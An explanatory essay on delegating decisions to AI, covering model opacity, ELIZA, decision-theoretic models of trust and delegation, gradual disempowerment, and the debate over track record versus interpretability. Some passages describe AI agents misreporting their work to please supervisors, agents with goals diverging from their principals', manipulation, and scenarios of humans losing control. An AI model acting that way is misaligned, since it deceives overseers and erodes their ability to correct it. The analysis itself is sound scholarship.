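# Whether we know enough about AI to give it important decisions and social roles

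## What is being handed to AI, and what there is to know about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer medical questions, screen loan applications, write and run software, and keep people company. Much of the recent growth comes from language models, which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer and act as the developers want. Many hundreds of millions of people use chatbots built on these models. Developers can measure much of what the systems do, but nobody can fully explain how the most capable ones get from a question to an answer. How much that matters depends on what people use a system for and which kind of knowledge is missing.

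Reliance means acting on an AI system's output or regularly turning to the system for output or company. Delegation is narrower. It means letting the system decide something that a person or institution would otherwise have decided. People can rely heavily on a system without delegating anything to it, and the four roles that AI systems now hold differ a lot in how much delegation they involve.

One role given to AI is adviser. For example, a woman with a rash on her arm describes it to a chatbot and asks whether she should see a doctor. She decides whether to follow the chatbot's recommendation, and she can check it with a pharmacist or by seeing how her arm looks the next morning.

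A decider is a system that makes the decision itself, and many deciders are much simpler than a language model. For example, a man applies online for a car loan, and the bank's scoring program rejects him within seconds, before any employee has looked at the form. The bank chose to use the program, but the applicant bears the consequences if it makes a mistake.

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal without anyone approving each one. If a user asks for a weekend in Lisbon under a certain price, the agent searches for flights, compares hotels, fills in the forms and pays with a stored card. The user has delegated perhaps twenty small decisions. She will never hear about most of them, and she may be unable to undo some, such as the purchase of a non-refundable fare.

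People also use AI as a companion, for company, emotional support and talk about their personal lives. A widower, for example, might talk to a chatbot most nights about his day. Most of this use involves no decisions, and there is often no right answer to compare the replies with, so accuracy is a poor standard for judging a companion. The role should be judged by how a year of these conversations affects the widower.

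These roles overlap, because a system's role depends on how people use it, whatever the product's label says. If the woman follows every recommendation without question, her adviser is in effect making the decisions. The widower will eventually ask his companion for advice, such as whether to sell the house.

### How developers make a language model

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. It combines the tokens with its parameters, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. These start out random, so the model's predictions are useless at first.

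Training changes the network's parameters. The training software takes a passage of text and compares the network's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next. The penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct token. It is about 4.6 if $p$ was 0.01, about 0.7 if $p$ was 0.5, and zero if $p$ was 1. The software then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, and moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in any grammar, geography or chemistry, but a network that somehow keeps track of them predicts better, so training tends to produce parameters that let it do so.

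At this stage the network only continues text. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the training text. Developers therefore train it further, using examples of good answers, ratings of its replies from people or other models, and problems whose solutions a program can check, such as sums or code. Each time, they adjust the parameters to make better outputs more likely.

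At the end of training, the developers have a very large file of numbers. They know how the calculation is laid out, because they designed it, and they can look up any parameter. But they have no statement of the form "recommend a doctor if the rash is spreading and the patient has a fever". Nobody wrote such a rule, and no step of the training would produce one, since the penalty depends only on the prediction and not on how the network reached it. Each prediction depends on a great many parameters, and each of those also contributes to a great many unrelated predictions, so developers can't work out how the network reached a prediction by reading the parameters one at a time.

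A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. A model's explanation of its own reasons is more output from the same calculation, and it may or may not match what went on inside. Interpretability research tries to find out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Opacity comes in degrees, so even partial success in this research is useful.

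### Mechanism, behaviour and consequences

Before recommending the chatbot to the woman with the rash, a careful person might want to know any of three things. The first is how the system works inside, meaning which computations lead from her description to the advice. The second is how it behaves when tested. Researchers could give it a thousand cases that dermatologists have already diagnosed and count how often it sends the right people to a doctor. The third is what happens when people use it, which here means whether those who ask the chatbot reach a doctor in time more often than those who don't. A good test score does not settle the third question, because she may describe the rash badly, ignore the advice, or find it so reassuring that she stops looking at her arm.

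Doctors have long known what some drugs do without knowing how they work. When Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, doctors could see that it reduced fever and pain. They knew almost nothing about how it did this until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation.

Doctors can also understand roughly how a treatment works without knowing whether it helps patients. In the 1980s they gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death and the drugs suppressed them. Doctors knew roughly how the drugs acted on the heart and could see the improvement on a monitor. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo and showed that they increased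 deaths.

The same gaps matter differently for different roles. For the companion, nearly everything we would want to know concerns the consequences. For the agent, a test may not include the rare step that cannot be undone. More generally, test results hold for cases like those in the test, and a good score can become worthless when the cases in use differ from them (distribution shift). Knowledge of the mechanism would help most there, at least in principle, because it could help predict what a system does in cases nobody has tried. The man who was refused a car loan may want a reason, and the bank's excellent repayment statistics do not provide one. People disagree about whether a proven record can make up for a missing explanation.

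### ELIZA, and Weizenbaum's objection

The question of what to hand over to computers is much older than language models. It arose from a program that its author, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, understood completely. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described how the program held typed conversations in English, in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

ELIZA scanned the user's sentence for keywords, which could be ranked, and applied a rule associated with the highest-ranking one. For example, a template split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule dropped the opening, swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program needed no information about hate to do this. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranked "I", so ELIZA could ask whom in particular the user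 had in mind. If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about fifty keywords.

The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because patients assume that a therapist has some purpose in what he says. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", it does not occur to the patient that the therapist might know nothing about boats. The user therefore supplied the understanding that the program lacked. Weizenbaum reported that it was very hard to convince some people that they had not been talking to a human being.

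Weizenbaum had hoped that explaining the program's inner workings would cure this, writing that once such a program is explained, "its magic crumbles away". But The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* retells the story of his secretary, who had seen him create the program and still asked him to leave the room for privacy soon after she started using it. He later wrote that very short exposures to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). This is one anecdote and one man's impression, and nobody measured how common such reactions were. Still, ELIZA is a very clear case in which the program's mechanism was fully understood but almost nothing was known about its consequences.

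The 1966 paper proposed a way to reduce that ignorance. Experimenters could let people believe that a human was typing in another room, make the program's replies gradually worse, and see when people stopped believing this. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted the program as a platform for studying how people interpret a machine's output, and that its success as a chatbot hindered that research. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) points out that ELIZA ran on fixed scripts and, unlike today's chatbots, did not learn from natural language. The episode is therefore evidence about users, but very weak evidence about what a language model can or cannot do.

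Weizenbaum observed in 1966 that officials and managers increasingly acted on computer output, and that someone who must judge whether to believe such output is in much the same position as someone typing to ELIZA. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) contrasted two sorts of program. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, rested on explicit theory, so a user who disputed a result (program errors aside) was disputing a piece of mathematics and could argue the point. The target-selection systems of the Vietnam War and the Pentagon's war games were patchworks that teams of programmers had put together over years. By the time anyone used them, most of the programmers had left, and no single person or small team could understand the whole.

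As a result, he thought, decisions came to be based on rules that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody could safely change those rules, because a substantial change to a system one does not understand is likely to break it. The policy makers still believed they were making policy, but the machine had gone from advising them to making the decisions, without anyone having chosen this. Nobody was responsible for its output any longer, and nobody had a basis for challenging it.

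Better knowledge would fix much of this. Weizenbaum seems to have thought so too. In another remark that Berry quotes, he argues that even huge computer systems need not be incomprehensible so long as they are models of robust theories. A language model looks harder to understand than the Pentagon's patchworks, since a programmer had at least written each patch in those systems.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but "the point is that they ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). He argued that they might reach correct decisions in some cases, but always on bases that no human being should be willing to accept. On this view, the limits on what computers should do are ethical, and no technical or mathematical result can determine them.

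John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review, which took the book to claim that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied making that claim and said he saw no way to set an upper bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He claimed that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world through a different history from a human's, so its intelligence must remain alien to certain human affairs. He also confirmed his view that there are tasks computers should not do.

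McCarthy and Weizenbaum used psychotherapy as a test case. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm the treatment does. He feared that a machine's patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he doubted that anyone should call that a cure.

Parts of this are open to evidence. Weizenbaum feared that patients of a machine therapist would come to see themselves as objects. He gave no data for this, but researchers could test it. He also wrote in the book that we have no way now of making computers wise and so ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The repeated "now" leaves open that someone might find a way.

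Setting both of these aside leaves what seems to be a claim that a person facing a prison sentence, for example, is owed the judgment of someone who has lived a human life, and that a correct verdict from another source is no substitute. This can be disputed, because a defendant whom a human judge wrongly sends to prison, when a program would have let him go, may care little about the judge's life experience. It is also unclear which decisions the claim covers. The closest the passage comes to a criterion is "tasks that demand wisdom", which leaves open whether deciding on a car loan is one of them.

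Weizenbaum's objection is moral, so more knowledge alone would not answer it. A complete account of the network, perfect test results and a trial in which the patients recovered would presumably have satisfied McCarthy, but Weizenbaum objected even on the assumption that the decisions would be correct.

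## When it is rational to delegate to an agent one does not fully know

Weizenbaum held that people should keep certain tasks however well a machine performs them. For all other tasks, people have to judge whether delegating a decision will go better than keeping it, usually while knowing little about the system that would make it. They already make such judgments about human experts. An investor hires a financial adviser whose fees she would rather not pay, and a patient lets a doctor choose the treatment although the doctor will spend less time on the case than the patient would like. Neither client can inspect how the expert thinks, and each expert's aims differ slightly from the client's, but delegating often still makes sense because the expert knows more.

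*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from examples like these and builds a mathematical model of when it is rational to delegate to an AI system. The model uses decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The standard rule in decision theory is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add up the results to get the option's expected value, and choose the option whose expected value is highest. The model applies this rule to delegating as it would to any other option.

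Economists call the person who might delegate a decision the principal and whoever would make it for them the agent. An agent in this sense can be a doctor, a loan-scoring program or an AI agent that books flights.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

The calculation depends on three properties of the agent. Accuracy is how close the agent's beliefs are to the truth. Alignment is how closely its goals match the principal's. Reach is the range of decisions and options that become available when this agent is in charge. A travel agent program that can compare thousands of fares in a minute has options that a traveller with a browser lacks. More reach can also be harmful. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation as an option that AI systems may have and people don't, and high-stakes automated negotiations as situations that people would never have got into by themselves.

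This list does not include the agent's inner workings. The principal needs probabilities for what the agent believes, what it wants and which decisions it will face, and the calculation is the same whether she gets them from tests, past results or knowledge of the mechanism. So the model does not rule out delegating to an opaque system, though opacity makes those probabilities harder to get.

### Trusting an agent with every decision

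Consider first an agent that shares all the principal's goals and would face the same decisions, so that the two differ only in what they believe. When should she be willing to hand over every decision she could possibly face? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare this to giving someone power of attorney, and they found the exact condition for it, which they call total trust:

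$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\right] \ge t \quad \text{for every quantity } X \text{ and every number } t$$

Here $X$ is any uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the profit on an investment. $\mathbb{E}(X)$ is the agent's estimate of it, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the principal's own estimate, and the vertical bar means "on learning that". For every quantity $X$ and threshold $t$, if the principal learns that the agent's estimate is at least $t$, her own estimate must then be at least $t$ too.

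Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal totally trusts an agent if and only if, in every decision problem, she expects the agent's choice to do at least as well as any option she could pick herself. It is easy to show that if total trust fails, there is some decision she should keep. Suppose, for example, that the agent sometimes estimates an investment's return at 10 or more, and that the principal, on learning this, would expect only 7. If the choice is between the investment and a guaranteed sum just short of 10, the agent takes the investment in exactly those cases, and she would do better to take the guaranteed sum every time. Proving that total trust is enough for every decision is harder.

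Total trust does not require the principal to adopt the agent's probabilities, or the agent to be certain. In one of their examples, the principal thinks two possibilities are equally likely. The agent gives the first a probability of 90% if it is true, and the second 80% if that one is true. In both cases the agent's opinion is closer to the truth than hers, so she should let it place her bets. An agent that gave 80% to whichever possibility was false would lose every even-money bet it placed for her.

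Hardly any real expert meets the condition, because it covers every decision, whatever the subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that you defer to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Similarly, a language model might be excellent at chemistry but hopeless at guessing what your sister would like for her birthday.

When goals differ as well, the demand becomes nearly impossible to meet. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, given a rich enough set of possible choices, a principal can accept delegation on every problem only if learning exactly what the agent believes and wants would bring her to agree with all of its preferences. A single disagreement is enough to rule this out. Suppose that in some circumstance she would prefer option *a* and the agent would prefer option *b*. Then one can construct a decision whose options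 yield *a* or *b* in that circumstance and are identical in every other. The agent picks *b*, which is worse for her, and nothing in the other circumstances makes up for it. For example, an AI agent might share everything a traveller wants except that it cares slightly more about finishing the booking quickly. For some pair of hotels, that small difference would lead it to book the wrong one.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the condition depends only on whether delegation ever does worse, not on how much worse. Losing a penny counts the same as losing a house. The result is a good reason not to delegate everything without exception, but it doesn't estimate how much we would lose in practice by delegating to a nearly aligned agent.

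### Trusting an agent with some decisions

Most delegation has limits, which help a lot because a disagreement between the principal and the agent does no harm if it would not change any decision within those limits. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet on rain. Someone will offer the principal a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, at a price she does not know yet. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent will estimate it at either 60% or 40%. She is certain that it will rain if the agent says 60% and that it won't if the agent says 40%, so she thinks the agent's estimates are much too cautious.

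Deciding alone, she would buy at any price below 0.50. The agent would buy below 0.60 when rain is coming and below 0.40 when it isn't. At a price of 0.50, she would break even on her own and make 0.25 on average by delegating, and delegating does no worse at any other price. So she should delegate all these bets, even though she and the agent would disagree about many of them. At a price of 0.90, an agent with an estimate of 60% turns the ticket down, though she would have bought it if she had known that estimate.

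*Local Trust*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong that explains the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives a less extreme case, in which an expert knows more than you about a subject but your own knowledge of it is still useful. A forecaster is a little overconfident. When she gives a 75% chance of rain, you would put it at 70%. Letting her choose your bets is better than choosing them yourself without hearing her forecast, but it is better still to hear the forecast, correct it to 70% and then choose.

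If you use the expert as an adviser, you get the corrected forecast. But you have to be there for every decision, and people often delegate to avoid that.

### An adviser who knows more and wants something else

In the rain example, the principal and the agent have different beliefs but the same goals. To study the effect of different goals, Herrmann and colleagues imagine a principal, Alice, who can open a box or leave it shut. The box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it shut gives her 0. Opening it gives her $(-5+3+8)/3 = 2$ on average, so without help she should open it.

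Bob knows a bit more than Alice because he has looked into another box and can rule out one of the two values that are not in hers. If he shares her goals, he opens her box whenever the average of the two remaining values is above zero. What the box contains and what Bob has ruled out can combine in six equally likely ways, and Alice's payoffs over the six add up to 14. Delegating earns her 14/6, or about 2.33, per box on average, so she should delegate.

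Bob now has goals of his own. With probability one half, he gets a private bonus of 4 whenever he opens the box. Otherwise, he loses 3 whenever he opens it. Alice doesn't know which is true. The table shows his decision in each case, with Alice's average payoff at the bottom.

| Value Bob has ruled out | Average of the other two | Bob shares Alice's goals | Bob gains 4 by opening | Bob loses 3 by opening |
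|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | opens | opens | opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | opens | opens | leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | leaves shut | opens | leaves shut |
| **Alice's average payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

With the bonus, Bob opens every box, which Alice could have done without him. With the cost, he opens only when he has ruled out the −5, and he passes up too many good boxes. Over the two possibilities she gets 23/12, or about 1.92, which is less than the 2 she gets by herself. Bob knows as much as before, but his knowledge no longer pays. (Herrmann and colleagues compare scores made of losses minus gains. Their printed score for Bob does not match their own table of cases, but the verdict against delegating stands either way.)

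A smaller difference in goals would have done no harm. If Bob's private interest in opening the box lay anywhere between −1.5 and +1, he would make the same decisions as when he shares Alice's goals, and she would still get 2.33. Greater knowledge could also make it worthwhile to delegate to Bob. Suppose he could look inside Alice's own box. With the bonus of 4 he would still refuse the −5, and with the cost of 3 he would still open the 8. Even if the cost led him to leave the 3 shut, she would average about 3.17. How much alignment is enough therefore depends on how much the agent knows and on how close the decisions are.

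The example also shows why the reasons behind a recommendation can matter more than the recommendation. If Bob truthfully told Alice which value he had ruled out, she could decide for herself and get the full 2.33 whatever his goals were. His recommendation alone doesn't help her, because she should open the box whatever he says. He advises against opening it only when he would lose 3 if she did and he has not ruled out the −5, and in those cases opening it still gains her 0.25 on average.

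Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, makes a similar demand of AI agents that write software. An agent might report that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That report could be true, or it could be something the supervisor will readily approve. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, the supervisor can check this and can tell when keeping the newer version would have been wrong. Lumbroso wants agents to state the condition behind every important choice. An agent can state a false condition, just as Bob can lie about what he saw, but somebody then has a chance to catch it. Lumbroso describes three episodes from his own work, which he presents as illustrations rather than controlled evidence.

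### How reach can reverse the verdict

Bob and Alice have so far faced the same box. To isolate the effect of reach, Herrmann and colleagues give them identical beliefs and goals and change only which boxes each can open. Alice can open three. The first contains −6, 3 or 9 and is worth 2 on average. The second contains −8, −4 or 12 and is worth 0 on average. The third contains −10, 2 or 3 and would lose her money on average, so she leaves it shut. If she is equally likely to meet each box, she averages 0.67. Bob can open the same three and two others, one containing 1, 2, 3 or 4 and one that always contains 5. He averages 1.9, although he knows no more than Alice. If his goals differed from hers in an ordinary way, and he kept a fee of 1.2 per box for himself, she would still gain by hiring him.

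Alice should therefore delegate if Bob's choices would, on average, have better results for her than her own choices would. The two averages cover different sets of decisions, because Bob would face different decisions than Alice would.

This applies to the Bob with the distorted goals, who earned Alice 1.92 when she could have had 2. If half the boxes he meets are of a new kind that she cannot reach, each containing a guaranteed 5, he opens those boxes whichever distortion he has. Her average rises to about 3.46, and she should now delegate to him. If the new boxes contain a guaranteed loss of 3 instead, the Bob with the bonus of 4 still opens them, and her average falls to about 0.2. His knowledge and goals are the same in every version. Herrmann and colleagues note that even an agent trying to do Alice as much harm as possible would be worth having if its worst option were better than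 her best.

The owner of an AI agent can quickly change what it is able to do by giving it a password, a credit card or permission to send email, without changing the underlying language model. Earlier tests showing that the agent was accurate and well-behaved are then not enough to decide whether delegating to it still makes sense. A bank's loan-scoring program, by contrast, can only approve or refuse loans, so the bank knows what kind of bad decisions it will make, even if it makes many.

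### Where the probabilities come from

The model assumes that the principal and the agent each choose whatever has the highest expected payoff by their own values and beliefs, and that both revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely holds. A neural network might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or it might pursue different things in different contexts.

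One defence of the theory is that even people who fall short of an ideal can use it as a guide. Another is that if delegating everything to a rational, easily understood agent requires near-perfect alignment, delegating everything to an erratic and opaque one can hardly require less. The second defence seems right, but it supports only the theory's pessimistic half, which concerns delegating everything. The optimistic half, that limited delegation can be worthwhile despite different goals, depends on the agent's goals staying roughly the same within the limits. If a booking agent has one goal when fares are low and another when they are high, restricting it to bookings doesn't make it predictable.

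Estimating the probabilities is a bigger difficulty. Alice knew the chances of each value in the box and of each distortion in Bob. Suppose she thinks that Bob either shares her goals or has the distorted ones. The figures above imply that she should delegate if she puts the chance that he shares them above 20%, which is useful if she can tell a 10% chance from a 30% one. Researchers can measure how often a real model is right on a given set of questions, and can to some extent test what it does when its instructions and its apparent goals conflict. But a company deciding whether to use an AI agent has nothing as definite as Alice's odds, and two careful people could put different guesses into the same formula and get opposite answers.

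Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who repeatedly faces the same sort of decision can learn whether to delegate by trying both delegating and deciding for herself, and keeping a running average of the results of each. In their simulations, she follows a standard rule that picks the option with the better average after adding a bonus to whichever she has tried less. The bonus keeps her from giving up on a good agent after a few unlucky results. The rule generally settled on the right policy, provided payoffs did not vary too widely.

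That proviso matters a great deal. Suppose the Bob who shares Alice's goals, and earns her an extra third of a unit per box, also has a small chance at each box of doing something that loses her 1,000 units. If that chance is greater than 1 in 3,000, delegating leaves her worse off on average. Alice could watch him handle a thousand boxes without trouble and still not know whether the chance was above or below that threshold. If the disaster came at the tenth box, she would have her answer, but she would already have lost the 1,000 units. Learning by trial also requires her to see the results. When Bob leaves a box shut, she may never find out what was in it, much as a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

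Herrmann and colleagues concede that learning by trial becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and they recommend their calculation for one-off decisions with large consequences. But the probabilities are hardest to get for these decisions, since repeated trials would have been the most obvious source of them. A principal in this position can sometimes do better by limiting the harm the agent can do, which is usually much easier than finding out what the agent wants. If Alice caps what Bob can lose at 100, the chance of disaster that she can tolerate rises from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300. Spending limits, a delay before payments go through and a ban on irreversible steps all limit harm in this way.

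### When everyone delegates

Each of these calculations involves one principal and one agent, but some proposals for supervising AI agents use a chain of other AI agents with a person at the top. Lumbroso argues that each agent in such a chain will work towards what the one above it is likely to approve, which always differs slightly from the task, and that these differences add up unnoticed along the chain. He bases this on how incentives work and does not measure the effect.

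The more serious objection concerns what can happen when many principals each delegate sensibly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any sudden jump in what AI systems can do and without any AI system seizing power. The paper starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have some reason to keep people reasonably content.

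AI systems that do people's work better or more cheaply would make institutions less dependent on people. A firm that replaces its staff, and later its managers, gains an advantage over firms that hesitate. A government that raises most of its money from automated companies depends less on the goodwill of wage earners. If AI systems write most of what people read and watch, they also influence what people want and vote for. Each change makes the others easier, because money buys political influence, laws determine who can earn money, and culture affects which laws seem acceptable. Eventually, people might still own shares and hold elections, but their choices would no longer have much effect.

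Decisions to delegate that are rational for each firm could together leave every firm worse off. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 100 firms gains 1 by delegating its decisions to AI, and that each delegation weakens shared institutions so that every firm loses 0.02. By delegating, a firm gains 1 and loses 0.02, so if it considers only its own interests, it should delegate whatever the others do. If all of them delegate, each gains 1 and loses 2. They are all worse off, even though each firm chose rationally and every AI system may have done exactly what its owner wanted.

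The example shows that such an outcome is possible, as happens when fishermen empty a shared lake. It isn't evidence that delegating decisions to AI causes collective harm on that scale, or any at all, and nobody has measured such harm. The argument also depends on delegation continuing to spread, which can only be forecast.

Some critics deny that handing over control would be a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay written in reply, argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that well-aligned AI could do better in all these respects, and that not handing over control to it could be a grave mistake. The essay estimates that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power in a few hands or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That figure is a guess, but the objection is a good one, because if AI systems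 really do what people want, it is not obvious why people would need bargaining power over them.

Much of the disagreement is about which people the systems would be aligned with. An AI system in a tax office would presumably serve the tax office, and one in a company would serve the company. In the example of the 100 firms, perfect alignment with each owner would not prevent the loss. It might help if the owners' AI systems could negotiate an agreement that the owners couldn't reach themselves. But a large company could afford many more and much better negotiators than an ordinary person.

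A commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* accepted a narrower version of the argument. He thought it more likely that some people would concentrate power among themselves than that humans would lose it altogether. One of the present obstacles he named to full disempowerment is that powerful societies are unlikely to give highly productive AI systems strong property rights until they are fairly confident the systems are aligned. He agreed that if such an obstacle disappeared, the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe would make it hard to restore. The difference between the two outcomes may matter little to people outside the small group with power.

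Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes each loss of influence lead to the next, but not the feedback that would slow the process, such as political movements and open conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. A widespread belief that AI was about to make people powerless could produce strikes, bans or upheaval long before it came true. He does not claim that this would end well, but he concludes that the future could unfold in many more ways than a smooth decline.

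The British monarchy is a useful test of the two views. The tax authority still collects money in the King's name, though he has almost no say in how much it collects or where it goes, so someone can keep a title long after losing the power that went with it. But the kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. That history favours Jedlička's view that people fight when they see themselves losing power, but the kings lost. Parliament could raise armies and taxes against the king, and workers have often stopped production by striking. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would lose such means of pressure first, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they resist early enough.

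*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. That would be learning by trial and error across a whole society, and it has the same weakness as Alice's experiments with Bob. It works if the damage shows up while it is still small and if people can take back the decisions they delegated. A traveller who dislikes her booking agent can easily go back to booking her own hotels. But a hospital that has let its radiologists go might notice within weeks that its software has become less accurate, and then need years to train new radiologists.

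## Whether a good track record can replace an explanation

In the delegation model of Herrmann and colleagues, past results can substitute for knowledge of how an agent works. A hospital considering a diagnostic program often has plenty of past results but knows almost nothing about how the program works. Some philosophers think good enough results justify using it, while others think someone should be able to follow how it reaches a serious decision.

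### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a general demand for explanations in medicine would harm patients. He accepts that the demand makes sense for some experts, such as structural engineers. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes, and she can use the same knowledge to work out how a different bridge would behave. Doctors rarely know that much. London gives the examples of aspirin and lithium. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although how it works is still uncertain.

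Doctors' explanations have also often been wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. When London wrote, roughly nine in ten drugs that entered development never won approval, and half of those that reached the last stage of trials failed there.

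London adds that doctors are opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with three other illnesses goes beyond what any trial has covered. She may be unable to say what she is relying on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. A program is at least easier to test than she is. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that some benefit makes up for their lower accuracy.

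He would set strict requirements instead. Regulators would approve a program for particular uses, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers would test it on data from several places and look for the conditions in which it fails, then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure what happens to patients. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against the charge that preferring it is a "lethal prejudice". Doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and a program does patients no good if their doctors ignore it. If doctors are right 80% of the time unaided, and follow an opaque program with 95% accuracy in only half of their cases, they will be right about 87.5% of the time. With an interpretable program that is 90%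 accurate, they would be right 90% of the time if they always followed it. This is a good objection to choosing programs by accuracy alone, but a weaker one to London, because the trials he asks for would include the doctors and would show which program helped patients more.

### Reliability as a justification

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a more general version of this view. They discuss computer simulations, such as climate forecasts, which take far more steps than anyone could check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could never justifiably believe one from a large simulation.

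Computational reliabilism holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. An example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrates the idea. A good cup from an unreliable espresso machine is just luck, but if a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, you can expect another tomorrow without knowing how the machine heats the water.

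You do need some reason to think it is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether several differently built models give the same result.
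- The history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Durán has since extended the theory to a broader range of algorithms, but some of these sources are much less useful for language models. Nobody has equations for good medical advice like those a climate simulation solves. Engineers can verify that the software multiplies the parameters correctly, but this doesn't show that the parameters are right. Agreement between several language models is also weak evidence if their developers trained them on much the same text, because they may all have learned the same mistake. The case for relying on a language model therefore has to rest mostly on its past and present results.

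Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that reliability is a property of the user and the system together. They give the example of a robot that helps the police explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen might show "door, 100%". A developer who knows the software's limits treats this cautiously, but an inexperienced officer may conclude that the object is certainly a door. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated room even though the software was working as intended.

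Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the success rate a system needs should rise with the harm a mistake could do. Most users cannot judge whether a system reaches that rate, so they need independent certifiers. The certifiers need developers to tell them what the main components are, how they work together and what problems to expect. So even computational reliabilism, which is meant to do without explanations, needs some information about the inside of the system. This seems right, and it amends the theory more than it refutes it.

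### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people usually don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she criticizes the common practice of keeping an opaque model and adding a second program to explain its outputs. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

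Rudin wants developers to build models that people can follow from the start. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. COMPAS can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that an algorithm derived from records in Broward County, Florida, and that was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

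Anyone can see what is objectionable about this list, such as its harshness to young men. A defendant can also check whether the court has counted his prior offences correctly. COMPAS's overall success rate would not show him whether his case is one of the failures. The man whose bank refused him a car loan is in the same position.

Rudin claims that complex methods often have little or no advantage when the data consist of meaningful items such as age, income and prior convictions. Many models tend to fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

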